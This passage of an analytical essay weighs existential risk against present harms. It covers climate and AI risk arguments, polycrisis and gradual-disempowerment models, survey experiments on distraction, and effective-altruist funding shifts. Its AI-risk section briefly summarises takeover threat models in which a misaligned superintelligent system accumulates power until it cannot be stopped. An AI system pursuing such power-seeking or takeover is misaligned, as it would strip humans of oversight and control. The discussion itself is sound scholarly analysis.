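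More recent evidence is mixed. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) argues that the risk from climate change is falling, because countries have made progress on emissions and scientists now consider extreme warming less likely for a given amount of carbon. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that, between 2014 and 2022, the IPCC also lowered the temperatures at which it expects serious harm, in some cases by about a degree. The commenter was somewhat sceptical of this change, but it could offset part of the reduction in risk.

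Kemp and colleagues also recommend considering the minimax rule, which ranks policies by their worst possible outcomes. The rule supports taking extreme warming seriously, but it can't rank climate change above AI or asteroids. If all three could cause extinction, the rule ranks them equally, and they can be ranked further only by probability.

### Small AI harms that add up

People who worry about disinformation and job losses from AI often disagree with people who worry about extinction. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that the two groups may be looking at different stages of the same danger.

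In the familiar scenario, which she calls decisive, a superintelligent system with the wrong goal gains power, and each gain makes it harder to stop, until it kills everyone or takes over permanently. In the scenario she calls accumulative, many smaller harms weaken society for years until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040:

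- Fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts.
- Criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories can design more dangerous pathogens.
- Governments watch everyone, and few people trust them.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.
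- A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and distrust gets in the way of repairs.
- Governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local problem can become global. This explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy recovered from Covid-19, and survivors of a worse disaster would still have books, tools and farmland. Her scenario is believable as a global catastrophe, but she needs more argument to show that it would be an existential one.

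Bales (2025) expands on that step in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world at first, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues a goal without limit. The model consists of three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will do much more damage together than separately, and the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

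The second claim rests mainly on the idea that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with others. Bales, drawing on work by Peter Turchin and others, describes how rising inequality makes more people want to join the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow it with the support of a resentful public, and the resulting unrest weakens the state. Rich people may also do little about the problem, because private hospitals and gated communities protect them from it. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on a solution, and repeated emergencies exhaust governments, as Covid-19 did in Britain.

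Bales sees three ways this could lead to an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could use AI to gain so much power that nobody could ever remove them. Competition could lead people to hand over most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests, or that pursue easily measured targets such as economic output at the expense of human well-being. Or society could become too weak to stop an AI takeover that it would otherwise have prevented.

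Kulveit and colleagues develop the second possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Bales cites. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems become better and cheaper, any company or country that refuses to use them falls behind. Once institutions no longer need people, they have less reason to look after them, and people gradually lose the money and influence they would need to reverse the process. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, so Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking argument don't apply.

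Much depends on whether voters and owners would keep control. If people still owned the companies and could dismiss the government, they could order the AI systems to serve them, and the systems might give good advice on how to do it. Bales expects the people who benefit to resist change, and thinks a country that tried to stop alone would lose out to its rivals. Treaties sometimes solve such problems, but countries would have to agree on one while they still had enough control to enforce it.

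Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, and the model does not estimate its probability. The paper deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong, but Bales notes that harms can also cancel each other out. For instance, a dramatic accident might persuade governments to regulate AI carefully.

These arguments weaken the division between existential and systemic problems more than the arguments about income inequality in rich countries do. If a small group ruled forever with the help of AI, extreme inequality of power would be the existential catastrophe, not just something that made one more likely. But Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. A program that unfairly rejects loan applications should be fixed, but fixing it would probably do very little to prevent the collapse of civilisation.

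### What past collapses can tell us

The only direct evidence of how societies collapse comes from history. Richards and colleagues group historians' explanations into three kinds. Some historians blame natural changes in climate, such as the droughts that contributed to the fall of the Classic Maya between about the eighth and tenth centuries. Others blame people for using up soil and forests, which can lead to food shortages and worsen inequality. A third group blames institutions that became too complex, unequal or corrupt to solve problems. All three causes seem to have contributed to the fall of Rome.

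Luke Kemp, the lead researcher on *Climate Endgame*, argues in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that inequality plays a central role in the collapse of societies. He says that as elites take more from the people and the land, societies become corrupt and divided, until a drought, disease or invasion they could once have survived brings them down. He also says that many ordinary people were better off after past collapses because they escaped their rulers' taxes and forced labour.

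The statistical evidence linking inequality to the collapse of states is less clear. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues analysed how long hundreds of premodern states lasted. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Growing inequality could explain this, but so could environmental damage or increasing complexity, and the lifespans alone can't show which was responsible. An earlier analysis by Samuel Arbesman, which Richards and colleagues cite, found that a civilisation's risk of collapse did not depend on its age.

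The effect of inequality is especially hard to test because nearly all large premodern states were very unequal. To show that inequality made them fragile, researchers would have to compare more unequal states with less unequal ones, but few ancient states left good records of income. A state can also end without disaster for most of its people, as when one dynasty replaces another.

Even reliable patterns from the past would be weak evidence about a global collapse. The Maya and the Romans had neighbours who carried on, so survivors could move away and later generations could borrow ideas from elsewhere. A collapse that affected every country would leave no such neighbours. Modern societies also depend on distant suppliers of food and fuel, and some have nuclear weapons. But trade can relieve a local famine, and people today know far more about farming and disease. Kemp and colleagues warn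 researchers to be careful when drawing lessons from premodern cases.

Humanity's long survival doesn't settle the question either. Natural hazards haven't ended it in about 2,000 centuries, so the chance that they will in any one century must be small, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). But industrial civilisation is only two or three centuries old, which is too short a record to show how likely it is to destroy itself.

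### How much risk a dollar removes

Suppose that all these connections are real. A funder who wants to reduce existential risk still has to compare work on a factor with direct work on a threat. The calculation for a factor is:

risk removed per dollar = total risk × share that runs through the factor × part of the factor that a dollar removes

For direct work, the second term is the threat's own share of total risk, and the third is the part of the threat that a dollar removes. In this example all the numbers are invented, total existential risk is 10%, and the funder has $1 billion:

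| | Engineered pandemics (direct work) | Great-power tension (factor) | Inequality (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total risk | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Contribution, in percentage points | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Part that $1 billion removes | 1% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Risk removed, in percentage points | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |

Inequality and engineered pandemics contribute equally to total risk here, but the same money does 100 times as much good when spent on pandemics. Great-power tension contributes half as much as either and still ranks first. Showing that something is a risk factor, even a large one, therefore doesn't settle where it ranks.

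The figure for inequality is low because a billion dollars is very little compared with what governments spend on pensions, schools and benefits. A funder might do better by campaigning for a change in the law. Suppose a new tax policy would reduce existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is 5% of inequality's contribution. A $1 billion campaign for it would then match the work on pandemics if it had a 20% chance of success. Few campaigns are that likely to succeed, but a cheap one could compete even if its chance were much smaller.

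Nobody knows how much inequality adds to existential risk, and Schmidt and Juijn don't estimate it. They also expressly leave open whether reducing inequality is the most effective way to help the long-term future. Their argument gives people who care about the future a reason to prefer a more equal society when other things are equal, but a funder with a limited budget has to choose between reducing inequality and other uses of the money.

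The calculation also leaves out benefits unrelated to existential risk. If every catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, a cut of 0.02 percentage points would save 1.6 million present lives in expectation, and a cut of 0.0002 points would save 16,000. For someone who counts only living people, the $1 billion spent on inequality would do as much good overall if its other benefits were worth as much as saving 1.58 million lives. That is about $630 per life, far less than it costs to save a life with bednets. A smaller estimate of extinction risk would make this target much easier to reach, so sceptics about extinction have more reason to put inequality first.

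By Ord's guesses, climate change as a risk factor contributes at most a tenth as much existential risk as AI does. For an extra dollar to reduce existential risk more when spent on climate change than on AI, it would have to remove more than ten times as large a share of the climate problem as it would of the AI problem. That seems unlikely for another solar farm, because governments and companies already spend so much on clean energy. It is more plausible for research into extreme warming and how societies could survive it, because this research costs little and few people do it.

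## Experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of the focus on existential risk think that attention given to one problem is taken from others, and that each warning about AI ending humanity makes it harder to deal with harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Researchers can test this claim more directly than most others in the dispute.

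### Who might be distracted

*Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that people should "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* the same year that people should focus on AI's real harms instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Some ethicists also argue that existential risk makes headlines so easily that it draws attention away from sharing AI's benefits fairly and protecting disadvantaged groups.

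Others have made the claim more recently. Bremmer (2026), in *The AI risks being ignored*, suggests that the AI risks in the headlines may not be the ones worth worrying about. Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, extends the complaint to climate change. Prideaux describes a gathering where some people worried about friends caught in floods in Nepal, while others crowded round a phone to discuss a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

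These critics are worried about different kinds of distraction:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction may worry less about present harms.
- **Media and political attention:** editors and lawmakers may spend time on extinction that they would otherwise have spent on present harms.
- **Money:** funders may pay for work on extinction with money that would otherwise have gone to present harms.

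Any of these could happen without the others. Voters might care about biased algorithms as much as ever while their parliament debated superintelligence. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, was mainly worried about lawmakers and money when she criticised the ranking in 2023.

All three also require talk of extinction to cause the distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits this argument into two steps: that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment, and that these effects distract people from present harms. It questions both steps. ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction, and more investment in AI wouldn't necessarily make people forget about bias.

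### What five headlines did to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction reduces public concern about AI's present harms. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

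In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

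Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. By the June experiment they were rating how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. These are the main effects of reading the headlines about existential risk:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
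| AI's ability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
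| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses, which makes a few low values likely by chance.

If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven changes in the ratings were rises, though only one was clearly more than chance. The only fall came in May, when participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. On its own, the May experiment gave some reason to suspect distraction.

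The June experiment was larger and found a slight rise instead. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is small and could easily be chance. Judging from the unadjusted P values, the June results would also be hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales.

Whichever headlines they had read, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if one of them could end humanity. Perhaps people gave both a high score because the scale didn't let them rate extinction far above everything else, or perhaps they don't think extinction is far worse than other harms.

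This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading, and Hoes and Gilardi did not follow them for months to see whether the effects grew or faded. The control group had also lived through the publicity about AI extinction in 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen many already.

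Participants can also rate every danger ten out of ten, but they don't have time to read every article or attend every protest. They were ordinary people who take online surveys, so their answers can't show how editors choose front-page stories or how ministers choose which bills to introduce. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems.

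### How bad people think extinction would be

Older experiments help explain why the headlines had so little effect on concern about present harms. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of Parfit's comparison between near-extinction and extinction. Participants ranked three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Most people in each sample ranked no catastrophe as best and 100% deaths as worst. The researchers then asked these people which difference was larger, the one between no deaths and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second found extinction "uniquely bad".

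| What participants considered | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophes alone | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The same catastrophes among zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| A very long and much happier future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

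Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly about the victims. More people noticed that extinction also ends a species' future when the victims were zebras, or when the cause was infertility and nobody died. In the American sample, the difference between the infertility scenario and the catastrophes alone was not statistically significant, but the other effects appeared in both countries. People who worked on reducing existential risk consistently found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

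Most people begin with concern for those who are suffering or dying, as critics of longtermism want, but a short reminder about the future changed many people's answers. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines were about danger from AI and didn't argue that trillions of future lives were at stake. A campaign that made that argument might have a different effect on how people compare extinction with present suffering.

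Changing people's minds about how bad extinction is doesn't necessarily change what they want governments to do about it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues, with 1 as the most important. The average positions were:

- healthcare: 2.6
- poverty: 2.8
- education: 3.5
- homelessness: 4.2
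- law and order: 5.1
- reducing the risk of human extinction: 5.3
- transport: 5.9
- car crashes: 6.7

Participants were sharply split on extinction, which the average doesn't show. Their answers varied more than random placement would produce, so many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom. In an earlier survey by the same team, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's "very highest priority". Those participants didn't have to put it above healthcare or poverty, which probably explains much of the difference.

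Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. They asked half of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. Answering this first lowered the median chance of human extinction they required before making its prevention the top priority, from 20% to 9.5%. But when they divided resources between extinction and current problems, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current problem) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), they averaged 0.64, compared with 0.54 in the control group, a difference small enough to be chance.

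In another experiment, 568 Americans either took a 10 to 15 minute lesson on expected value or went straight to the questions. The lesson made no difference to their priorities, which averaged about −0.7 in both groups, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Their results give some reason to doubt this, because the control group slightly favoured preventing extinction in the first experiment and current problems in the second. The two experiments had different participants, but the order and wording of the questions may have affected the answers more than either lesson did. Still, if a lesson in longtermist reasoning doesn't lead people to prioritise preventing extinction over healthcare, a few headlines probably won't either.

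### Messages that make people want to act

Campaigners have a practical interest in the same question. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and the others for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want a public movement for AI regulation and take the danger of extinction seriously.

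On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Having to choose prevented participants from rating every message highly.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. It did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth out of six.

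If extinction is the least persuasive of these themes, it is unlikely to be taking public energy away from jobs and children. But inequality also did poorly, so these results offer little support to critics who hope to replace talk of extinction with talk of inequality.

Three messages are too few to represent a theme, though. A single message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, so a different set of warnings about extinction might have scored higher. The scores also only compare messages with one another, so they don't measure how many people would sign a petition, or whether someone who heard about extinction would then refuse to sign one about jobs.

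Trippenbach and colleagues propose using worries about children and jobs to win rules that also protect against catastrophe, such as independent audits and safety testing before release. If that worked, concern about present harms would help reduce existential risk. They admit a campaign might win only minor measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

Google searches suggest that concern about different AI harms can rise together. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" increased after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023. After adjusting for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk were associated with slightly fewer about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other present-harm topics showed no clear relationship. This is weak evidence about cause, because ChatGPT was increasing curiosity about all AI topics at the time.

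Trippenbach and colleagues found a clearer example from August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly when searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had stayed near zero through the big events of the AI safety movement, rose too. In this case, a present harm seems to have drawn attention to extinction.

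The claim that talk of extinction reduces public concern about present harms looks mostly wrong. The best experiments found no consistent reduction, and the search data fit this result. An effect could still build up over years.

### News and politics

Distraction is more plausible in newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The paper accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but considers the questions about political agendas, regulation and funding still open.

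A House of Lords committee in Britain warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The warning describes a risk and does not measure whether policymakers were actually distracted. The committee itself was clearly still paying attention to present harms.

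Two events in the autumn of 2023 give conflicting evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, as well as more extreme dangers. A few days later, Britain held an international AI safety summit, where three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said they thought other processes were better suited to harms such as discrimination.

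The difference may be partly because an executive order can always have another section, while a two-day summit has time for only so many sessions. Distraction is most likely when an agenda has limited room. Even then, leaving out a session does little harm if the subject gets proper attention elsewhere, but it does a great deal if the subject is neglected there too.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, once believed that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but has since said he was wrong. He now thinks it has distracted neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, despite their reluctance to cooperate. His account is useful evidence because he changed his mind, but it is still one person's reading of events.

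Studies of texts have also found a mixture. *WHO and artificial intelligence* distinguishes "strong" stories about AI, which include superintelligence and extinction, from "weak" ones about particular uses. It quotes earlier work that found a "remarkable ambivalence" between the two in policy documents. This shows that the documents still discuss present-day uses, but officials could keep a paragraph on medical software while spending most of their time on something else.

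To test whether stories about extinction displace news about present harms, researchers would need to count stories about those harms before and after a surge in extinction coverage, and compare the change with what they would expect without the surge. Hoes and Gilardi cite work on British headlines that links alarming coverage of AI to existential themes. That work shows what kind of alarm newspapers publish, but not which stories they dropped to make room for it.

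Casual counts of news coverage are no substitute for experiments, since people on both sides can produce them. In September 2026, The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* complained that a Russian drone whose onboard chip had chosen its target got only a few paragraphs of coverage in a few places. By its own "unscientific count", the media that weekend carried multiple heatwave stories and 156 articles about hosepipe bans. Prideaux made the opposite complaint a few weeks later.

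The claim that talk of extinction draws media and political attention away from present harms is therefore unproven. This has probably happened in some meetings with short agendas, but there is no good evidence of a general shift.

### Has AI pushed out climate change?

A stronger version of the claim is that AI has displaced concern about other problems altogether. *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (The Star, October 2026) described both as frightening, human-made dangers and said AI had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation". This would be an example of distraction only if interest in climate change had fallen because of talk of extinction.

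AI has become a bigger worry. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found that respondents considered AI a less important problem than climate change, war or unemployment. A year later, fears about AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of what Americans fear, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Fear of corrupt officials came first, as it usually does, followed by AI harming the political process in third place and AI hurting the economy in seventh. Both AI fears ranked above climate change.

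But those fears are about democracy and livelihoods rather than extinction, and critics of the focus on existential risk want people to discuss both subjects. Fear of AI replacing people at work ranked just below climate change. The change from 2025 may also be smaller than it looks, because people who don't name "AI" as a leading problem may still be frightened when a survey describes a particular harm.

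Interest in climate change doesn't seem to have fallen either. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) found that the share of Americans afraid of climate change affecting where they live rose from 38.4% in 2024 to 41.5% in 2025. Fear of AI replacing workers also rose, from 46.8% in Chapman's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) to 49.2% a year later. In 2026, Gallup found that 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change, close to the record, according to the essay *the wrong apocalypse*.

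Americans are also looking for more information about climate change. Climate Opinion Research Exchange's *Even if politicians aren’t talking about it* (2026) reports that Google searches for it were 29% higher in 2026 than in 2025. The comparison excludes every April because Google's own Earth Day links had produced huge spikes in some years. Searches in 2026 peaked in February, when the Trump administration repealed the legal finding that allowed it to regulate greenhouse gases, so some of the increase may be a reaction to that news. Interest might also have grown even faster if people hadn't been paying attention to AI. But the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has made people stop thinking about climate change.

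Politicians may well be talking about climate change less. The group reports this as conventional wisdom and blames Donald Trump for making the subject toxic in the United States. If that is right, climate change would have lost political attention even if nobody had mentioned AI and extinction.

Fear of extinction is now widespread as well. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports a poll from the same autumn, in which over 90% also thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI. Worry about survival and worry about the climate can evidently be high at the same time. Neither figure shows which danger people would reduce if they had to choose one.

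### Money

Finding out whether funders have taken money away from present harms requires tracking grants, since surveys and search data can't show it. Early signs among organisations that work on present AI harms were reassuring. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the wave of publicity about extinction. This raised its annual funding from about $114,000 to about $443,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

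These grants rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but they are too few and too early to show what happened across the field. The foundations might have given more if extinction hadn't been in the news, or the publicity might have drawn their attention to AI. They also never had to choose between AI safety and malaria. Distraction is much more likely at a funder that pays for both from the same budget, where a larger grant for one can leave less for the other.

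## Shifting priorities among funders and advocates, and the charge of mission drift

Coefficient Giving funds both AI safety research and malaria prevention, so it has to decide how much to give each. Its choices, and those of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, are a good test of the complaint that effective altruism has abandoned the poor.

A malaria charity that starts funding AI research has drifted from its mission, however useful the research is, because its donors gave money to fight malaria. Mission drift is harder to prove against an organisation that exists to do as much good as it can, because its leaders can present almost any new plan as a better way of doing good, whether they have learned something or are following fashion.

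Some people make the opposite charge, that longtermists are leaving extinction for broader political problems. Four questions help to separate drift from learning in both cases:

- Did the organisation give its reason for changing before it changed?
- Does the change follow from new evidence?
- Did donors and staff agree to it?
- Did anyone take over the old work, or did it just stop?

These questions leave out the people who depended on the old work, who usually have no say.

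### From malaria nets to AI

GiveWell recommends charities that save lives cheaply in poor countries. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as a GiveWell project. Its staff were interested in catastrophic risks early on. In a progress report first published on GiveWell's blog, Open Philanthropy said it now felt it knew two kinds of cause well, US policy and these risks. It began funding AI safety in 2015, and 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. The movement's interest in existential risk is therefore much older than the recent publicity about AI, although far less money went to it at first.

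The clearest case of existential risk competing with global health for funding came in October 2023. Berger and Oehlsen (2023) announced in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years* that Open Philanthropy would give $100 million a year to the charities GiveWell recommends, down from $350 million in 2022. They explained that Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021, and that the funder had found promising new health and development programmes, such as work on air pollution in South Asia. It had also found more opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks, and now planned to spend less on its whole global health and wellbeing portfolio than it had expected.

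GiveWell lost so much funding because of how Open Philanthropy chose its grants, which was to estimate how much good each would do per dollar and set a minimum bar. In 2022 a health grant had to save a year of healthy life for roughly $85 to $90, and by late 2023 for about $50. Other donors were already paying for GiveWell's best projects, so Open Philanthropy's money went mostly to those near the bar, and even a small rise in the bar ruled out many of them.

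GiveWell estimated that its top charities prevented a death for around $5,000, so cutting its funding by $250 million a year could mean up to 50,000 more deaths annually. The actual number was probably much lower, because GiveWell was still spending the 2022 money, its other donors were giving more, and some of the money it lost went to other health work. It's also unclear how much of the cut was due to concern about catastrophic risks, since the fall in assets alone would have greatly reduced GiveWell's funding. But Open Philanthropy gave those risks as one reason for the cut, so work on them did compete with GiveWell for money.

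Open Philanthropy handled the change carefully, discussing the cut with GiveWell for months beforehand and promising three years of funding. Cari Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main funder, sat on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive sat on Open Philanthropy's. The funders had evidently agreed to the change. Berger and Oehlsen also said the new split was within the range they had previously made public. But that range was wide enough to stay within easily, and charities couldn't use it to predict what would cause their funding to fall.

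### Shares and sums

A cause can receive a smaller share of a growing budget and still get more money, so both figures matter. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, gives rough shares for a network of more than 70 organisations that raise or distribute money on effective altruist principles. These are the figures for 2025, with the sums they imply:

| Source of money | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risk |
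|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 35% ($350 million) | 50% ($500 million) |
| GiveWell's other donors | $490 million | 100% ($490 million) | None |
| Everyone else | $490 million | 40% ($200 million) | 20% ($100 million) |
| Whole network | $2 billion | 50% ($1 billion) | 30% ($600 million) |

Most of the remaining money went to animal welfare and climate change.

Global health was still the movement's largest cause in 2025, though no longer Coefficient Giving's. Catastrophic risk received about 20% of $1.2 billion in 2024, or $240 million, so its funding rose two and a half times in a year. Funding for global health almost certainly rose too, because in 2024 it received only part of the remaining $960 million, with some going to animals and the climate.

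Moore's figures are approximate, but Coefficient Giving's own accounts broadly support them. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) gives a total of "over $400 million" for helping people and farm animals, close to the 45% that Moore's shares imply. But that total includes campaigns to build more housing in California, so the money for the world's poorest people may be less than the table suggests.

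Incomplete data can make funders appear to have drifted. Jacco (2025) compiled grants by cause and at first saw a "squeeze" on global health to pay for AI and other longtermist priorities. After readers supplied missing grants, Jacco withdrew some of the original conclusions. One reader calculated from the earlier data that global health funding had fallen by 9% between 2022 and 2024, while longtermist funding had fallen by 13%. If those figures are right, global health's share of their combined funding grew slightly during the years when Open Philanthropy cut its support for GiveWell.

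The figures for 2026 make the charge harder still to sustain. These are Coefficient Giving's commitments to the charities GiveWell recommends and to its two main areas of work on catastrophic risk:

| Year | GiveWell's recommendations | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $350 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $100 million | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $100 million | $351 million | $65 million |
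| 2026 | $1 billion | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September |

The figures for AI and biosecurity come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The AI column covers technical research, security and efforts to bring more people into the field. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work in August 2026, more than in all of 2025.

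Support for GiveWell grew even faster. Coefficient Giving had planned to give $175 million in 2026 but raised this to $1 billion, which will nearly double the total it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. It also lowered its bar for health grants, which can now cost up to $100 per year of healthy life gained. GiveWell may not spend all the money at once. Its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecasts that its total grants in 2026, including other donors' money, will also be about $1 billion.

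Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state", so it doesn't mean that global health has permanently returned to first place. The funder expects many new donors soon and wants to save lives cheaply before those donors fund the best projects. It also thinks that if people manage advanced AI safely, the world could become so much richer that it needs less health aid. People who expect powerful AI soon can therefore have a reason to spend more on malaria now.

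The surge in giving relies on donations that may never arrive. Coefficient Giving says in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that future donations are as likely to be very low or zero as to be much larger than it expects. Much of the expected money depends on the AI boom, because some likely donors have grown rich from AI companies. If those companies lost most of their value, health charities that had expanded could face another sudden cut, this time because of lost donations rather than a decision to prioritize AI over malaria.

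### Did the evidence justify the increase?

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he writes that he at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He half expected AI progress to slow down each year, but it didn't. He now thinks people who expected powerful AI soon have made much better predictions than he did.

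This looks more like learning than mission drift, because Berger changed his mind after AI progressed faster than he expected. Forecasters in general also underestimated AI progress. But fast progress is stronger evidence that powerful AI will arrive soon than that it will be dangerous, and the case for spending money on safety depends on both. Berger also notes that people who extrapolate from recent trends can create financial bubbles.

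The increase is hard to justify by importance alone. Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget will have grown about sixfold in two years. If Coefficient Giving were the field's only funder, AI safety would be a sixth as neglected under 80,000 Hours' formula, and would have to be six times as important or tractable for an extra dollar to do as much good as before. The field has other funders, so the true factor is probably smaller, but AI safety would still have to be several times as important or tractable.

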